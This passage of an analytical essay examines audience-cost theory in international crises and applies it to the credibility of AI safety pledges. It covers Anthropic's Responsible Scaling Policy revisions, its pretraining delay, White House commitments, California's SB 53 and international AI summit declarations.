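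Slantchev replies that the first two claims are hard to reconcile. If leaders avoid public commitments because these would bind them, the penalty must be real, but if opponents are right to ignore such commitments, it is unclear why leaders would avoid them. He also finds support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other over the upper Nile, the British government published its correspondence, and public anger then ruled out even minor concessions. In 1911 the German foreign secretary deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and his government suffered heavy political damage when it settled for less.

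I think the two claims can both be true if a penalty binds a leader without the opponent noticing it. That would be dangerous, because the leader could no longer retreat but the opponent would see no reason to give way. Snyder and Borghard point out that the British public was furious about Fashoda before the government published anything. The German government may have suffered for accepting a humiliating settlement rather than for breaking its word.

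Defenders of the theory can also use the selection effect to explain why historians find so few punished leaders. Snyder and Borghard answer that a penalty can influence a crisis only if the leader risks incurring it, and that leaders do sometimes drop threats, so we can observe what happens to them. The first claim is too strong, because a penalty that no leader ever incurs can still change what leaders do. The second is more convincing, but the leaders who drop threats may be those who expected mild punishment. Eden, for example, could read polls showing that most voters did not want a war.

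Selection explains the shortage of punished leaders better than it explains the private records. If fear of punishment stopped a leader from retreating, the leader would probably have discussed it with advisers, as Kennedy did. If an opponent gave way because that leader could not retreat, the opponent's papers should show signs of this reasoning. Snyder and Borghard found few such signs in their cases, which is stronger evidence against the theory than the shortage of punished leaders.

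Leaders may also have good reasons not to use the mechanism even if it works. Baum (2004) argues in *Going Private* that American presidents often keep crises with modest strategic stakes private, giving up the credibility they could gain by speaking openly.

### Counting only real threats

Case studies cover few crises, so other researchers have looked for audience costs in large datasets. The most widely used, the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, records threats and uses of force between states since 1816. In several studies, researchers found that when a democracy started a dispute, its target was less likely to respond with military action. They concluded that democracies make more credible threats.

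Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged this conclusion in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). They found that the standard datasets consist largely of events in which no leader made the kind of threat the theory is about. A border skirmish, for example, counts as a dispute even if neither government demanded anything. The usual measure of success is also poor because it treats a target that ignores a threat the same as one that gives in, since neither responds with force.

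Downes and Sechser instead examined 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. They found no relationship between whether the threatening state was a democracy and whether the target complied. In 2017, other researchers corrected errors in the older dispute data, and the democratic advantage disappeared there too.

This is good evidence against a large democratic advantage but weaker evidence against audience costs, since autocrats may face them too. It also leaves out threats meant to deter, which are harder to study because when they succeed, nothing visible happens. In the hostage crisis, Carter's demand that Iran release the hostages failed, but his warnings not to harm them or put them on trial seem to have worked.

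Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, who inferred audience costs from a model of how leaders behave, give the theory more support. They estimate that a larger audience cost makes a country more willing to start disputes, because the country can expect to stand firm and force its opponent to back down. It also discourages others from starting disputes with that country, and they estimate that this second effect is large enough that higher audience costs everywhere would make the world more peaceful. The size of the cost depends partly on press freedom, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries. These results assume that leaders understand and anticipate audience costs, which Snyder and Borghard dispute.

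### Autocrats have audiences too

Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that an autocrat's audience is the elite around him. Its members can punish him only if they coordinate, since anyone who moves against him alone is likely to be imprisoned or killed. Coordination is easier when the leader does not personally control the secret police, and more attractive when officials can expect to keep their jobs after he falls. The risk of punishment makes his threats more believable only if foreign governments can see that he is vulnerable.

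The Soviet Union after Stalin met these conditions fairly well. The officials who removed Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the KGB's cooperation, and nearly all top officials kept their positions afterwards. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and foreign observers had no reason to think anyone could challenge him.

Weeks tested the argument on disputes between 1946 and 1999. The table shows her estimates of how often the target responded with military action, after adjusting for military power, distance, alliances and the issue at stake.

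| Type of government that started the dispute | Chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy, single-party regime or monarchy run by a ruling family | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist dictatorship | 48% |

The estimate for military regimes is too imprecise to distinguish them from stable democracies. On these figures, democracies have an advantage over personalist dictators but not over most other autocrats. But Weeks used the dispute data that Downes and Sechser criticize, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. She also measured how targets reacted, not whether elites punished leaders for backing down.

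Ordinary citizens can also serve as an audience in an autocracy. Jessica Chen Weiss, in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), argues that the Chinese government shows resolve by letting people protest against a foreign country. Nationalist crowds can turn on the government if it seems weak, and they become harder to disperse as they grow. Allowing them to gather therefore creates an immediate risk of unrest and makes later concessions more dangerous. The government can instead show that it wants to cooperate by stopping protests early, at the risk of being called unpatriotic.

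Weiss contrasts China's handling of two crises with the United States. The government allowed large protests in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001 after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. Her account is unusual in this literature because it covers reassurance as well as threats. Allowing or preventing protests works as a signal only if foreign governments believe that protests are a real danger to the leadership. If they think that officials staged the protests and can end them at will, the protests reveal little.

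### Reputation among other governments

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) questioned whether leaders who break a threat lose credibility with other governments, which could happen even if nobody at home punishes them. Drawing on crises from the decade before the First World War, Mercer argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. When an adversary backs down, its rivals are pleased, so they assume the situation forced it to and expect it to stand firm next time. An ally that backs down disappoints its partners, so it is more likely to get a reputation for weakness.

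Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), argued that leaders judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to do so. Between 1958 and 1961, Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to leave Berlin and let them pass. If past conduct mattered most, American and British officials should have begun to dismiss his threats. Press found that they instead took them more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

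Both books study how governments judge each other once a crisis has begun, which raises the selection problem again. Countries with a reputation for weakness may be challenged more often than those with a reputation for firmness. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo looked for this effect in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) and found that countries that had backed down in past disputes were more likely to face new ones, not just repeats of the same quarrel. Countries that back down may also be weaker in ways the data do not capture, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that past conduct hardly matters.

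In an experiment reported in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Yarhi-Milo asked Americans which of two countries was more likely to stand firm in a dispute. Military capabilities, stakes, signals and past behaviour all influenced their answers. The respondents also thought democracies were more likely to back down than autocracies, the opposite of what Fearon expected.

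## The record of AI pledges by companies and governments

To punish an AI company for breaking a pledge, employees can resign, customers can buy elsewhere, investors can sell their shares, and legislators can regulate it, but voters cannot remove its chief executive. Employees are best placed to notice a breach because they know which models the company is training and how well it secures those models. Customers and investors control more of its money, but they mostly see finished products and published reports.

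Recruits may have influence out of proportion to their numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports that many people joined the company because of some responsible practice it was known for. He says that once a few of them had explained their choice to the companies they had turned down, those companies became much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, which describes a reward for good conduct rather than a penalty for a broken promise.

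### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first framework of its kind from an AI company. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger protections against misuse and theft. If the company could not put those protections in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

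A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let the company loosen its restrictions under certain conditions, which later became broader. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, the 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's pledge to pause therefore depended on what competitors did, but many people thought it was unconditional, and Anthropic did not correct them.

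Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. It kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the more demanding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, which it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

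Holden Karnofsky helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the original idea was for a company to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had publicly linked to safety. He never expected the policies to work like contracts. He credits this pressure with making Claude much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, a task that required cooperation from many busy teams. When Anthropic considered changing these protections, people often pointed out that it would have to explain the changes in the next update to its public safeguards report, which discouraged changes that would increase risk.

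The mechanism worked less well when compliance required a larger sacrifice. Karnofsky believed the next level of safeguards would require stopping development, possibly for years, and he doubts any leading company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. In Fearon's terms, the penalty for breaking the pledge was large enough to make Anthropic build better filters but probably too small to make it accept falling behind its competitors.

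A large penalty for breaking a pledge can also discourage honesty about whether the pledge applies. A president who threatens to defend a country cannot easily deny that an invasion has happened, but Anthropic itself judged whether its models had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that they had not, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. An audience that wants to punish breaches therefore needs an independent way to check whether a pledge applies.

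Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits instead of assuming that any weakening is dishonorable. Flexibility is valuable when nobody knows which safeguards will matter in three years. But a company that can revise a pledge freely can avoid the penalty for breaking it by revising it first. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company revised its pledge because it learned something or because the pledge became inconvenient.

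Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's commitment to pause had made deploying a model without adequate safeguards a greater risk to its reputation. In their view, such a deployment would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They expect a weaker reaction to a report that admits the risk is too high but justifies deployment anyway. They were less worried than some others about losing the commitment, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

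### What Anthropic lost

The clearest loss was trust. Williams and Freund report that some people felt Anthropic had made the commitment seem more binding than it was, and that this could make its new promises less believable. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they came to accept much of the company's reasoning and concluded that it was better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. This resembles the experiments in which people forgave a leader more readily when someone else vouched for the leader's reason.

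Investors did not desert Anthropic, which later sold shares to the public at $83 each, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. That does not prove the revision was harmless, because nobody knows how the company would have done if it had kept the commitment. Anthropic also changed the policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. The case therefore suggests that a company may lose little by withdrawing a pledge early and explaining why, though it could lose much more by releasing a dangerous model in open defiance of one.

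Some promises to delay remain. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company will delay development or deployment as needed in two situations, both of which involve models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
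- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk.

Anthropic decides whether either situation has arisen. Neither promise binds it if a competitor is close behind and careless, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

The policy gives employees more ways to hold Anthropic to its pledges than it gives the public. At least 200 employees must receive unredacted risk reports, staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic will also hire an outside party roughly once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. This review covers only procedure, such as whether Anthropic published its reports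 on time, and doesn't assess whether its models are safe.

### A delay with a cost up front

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which is how reliably the model's behavior matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

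A promise alone ties a company's hands, while weeks lost to a pause are a sunk cost. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that cared only about winning would be reluctant to copy the delay.

The true sacrifice may be much smaller, because other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. A delay that barely slows progress probably doesn't give up much of a competitive lead either. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.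 The shares had fallen the week before and the essay contained other announcements, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay itself, but it gives no sign that investors expected a heavy loss.

Outsiders also cannot easily verify the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. That is plausible, but employees would have to know what would have happened otherwise.

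In the same essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. This requires nothing of the company until it has such a model. Anthropic is adopting the rule "as an experiment", so it could drop it without clearly breaking its word. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the wait inadequate, and it is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. But the 14-day wait could matter more than the training delay. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress at Anthropic would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

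In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, responded to earlier temporary slowdowns by telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic has since taken a step toward making its conduct verifiable. It has started working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. If they can publish what they find, the public would no longer have to rely on the company or a whistleblower to learn how it behaves.

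### Promises that few people check

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on subjects such as safety testing, security and reporting what their systems can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and 11 of them scored zero.

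A company that scored zero may still protect its models well and say little about it. But audiences cannot punish a careless company if they cannot distinguish it from a secure one.

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Independent audits could fix part of the disclosure problem if the public can read the results. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the signatories' obligation is only "morally binding", so a company that ignored the audits would risk its reputation but not a legal penalty.

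No published experiment appears to have tested how people react when an AI company or government breaks a safety pledge. The closest evidence on what companies lose by breaking a pledge comes from climate policy. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Nine percent of the companies missed their targets, and companies stopped reporting on 31% of the targets. They found no significant penalty for failure in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals.

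Announcing the targets, however, had improved the companies' media coverage and environmental ratings. Companies gained from making a promise and lost little by missing it, which is the reverse of what a credible commitment requires. They probably lost little because hardly anyone noticed, as the media reported on only three of the 88 failures.

With 88 failures, the study could have missed a small penalty, and companies that expected a large penalty may have made sure to meet their targets. AI companies also receive far more attention than a typical manufacturer with an emissions target. But an AI company can also let a pledge disappear, by no longer mentioning it or by replacing the document that contained it.

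### Turning a pledge into a legal duty

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, adds legal penalties to reputational ones. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

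Under this law, punishing a company for breaking its framework doesn't depend on anyone organizing a boycott. But companies still write their own frameworks, and they can weaken them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore punishes breaking a promise much more than withdrawing one. The maximum fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. For larger companies, the embarrassment of an official finding may be worse than the fine.

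A company can also keep its legal duties separate from its more ambitious promises. Anthropic, for example, meets the California requirements through a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A commitment that appears only in the policy probably still depends mainly on reputation, unless the company makes misleading statements about it.

### What governments have promised

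Most international AI declarations are too vague to break. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and resolved to cooperate on understanding the risks. The declaration may have helped by getting rivals such as the United States and China to acknowledge the same dangers, but it gave audiences almost nothing to check. A government could do very little about AI safety for years and still argue that it had complied.

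The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced firmer promises, though they came from companies. Sixteen of them agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set out in those frameworks. Anyone could check whether a company had published a document by the deadline. Williams and Freund count 12 companies, including Anthropic, that had adopted such frameworks by early 2026. The promise not to proceed is harder to check because the companies set the thresholds and measure the risks themselves. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment seems to conflict with the promises it signed in Seoul.

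Later summits did not make governments' duties much more specific. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the New Delhi declaration a year later again relied on voluntary cooperation. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026).

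A signatory to the Paris Call that hid a serious incident would have broken its promise to share alerts. The promise to test "where appropriate" is harder to check, because a signatory can decide that testing was not appropriate. The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

### Promising restraint to a rival

Governments may eventually need to make much harder promises. If one country seemed close to building AI powerful enough to overthrow its rivals, those rivals might try to sabotage its projects or attack first. Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI against its rivals' survival.

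They see two serious problems with relying on audience costs. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and the gains from breaking it may exceed any audience cost. Experiments on promises of restraint give little reassurance about the first problem, since some found a penalty for breaking them and others did not. The second problem may be worse, because a country that had removed its rivals would no longer have to worry about whether they believed its next promise.

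Patell and Guest reply that partial reassurance may be enough to prevent sabotage. For example, suppose a rival would lose 10 if the United States used AI against it, and would lose 4 by removing the danger through sabotage. If it thinks the chance of being attacked is 50%, its expected loss is 5, so sabotage is worthwhile. If a promise lowers its estimate to 35%, the expected loss falls to 3.5, and the rival does better to wait, even though it still does not trust the United States.

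This works only if the rival's estimate is near the point where it would change its mind. If the estimate started at 90%, the same 15-point reduction would make no difference. The rival must also believe that the promise constrains the president, and Snyder and Borghard found little sign that foreign governments reason this way about domestic politics.

Actions may therefore reassure a rival more than declarations do. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommend that governments and companies use costly signals to make their intentions clearer. Their examples include investing in AI testing facilities and tracking how data centers use AI chips. They also discuss Anthropic's earlier decision to show restraint by holding back Claude until another company had released a similar product, which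 meant giving up a commercial opportunity.

A testing center costs money but does not stop a government from using AI aggressively, and a hostile government might want one because it would make its weapons more reliable. Chip accounting is more informative if the rival can inspect the records, because a government planning a secret project would have more to lose by allowing inspections. They could also expose military secrets or help the rival catch up, so even a government that intends to keep its promise may refuse them.
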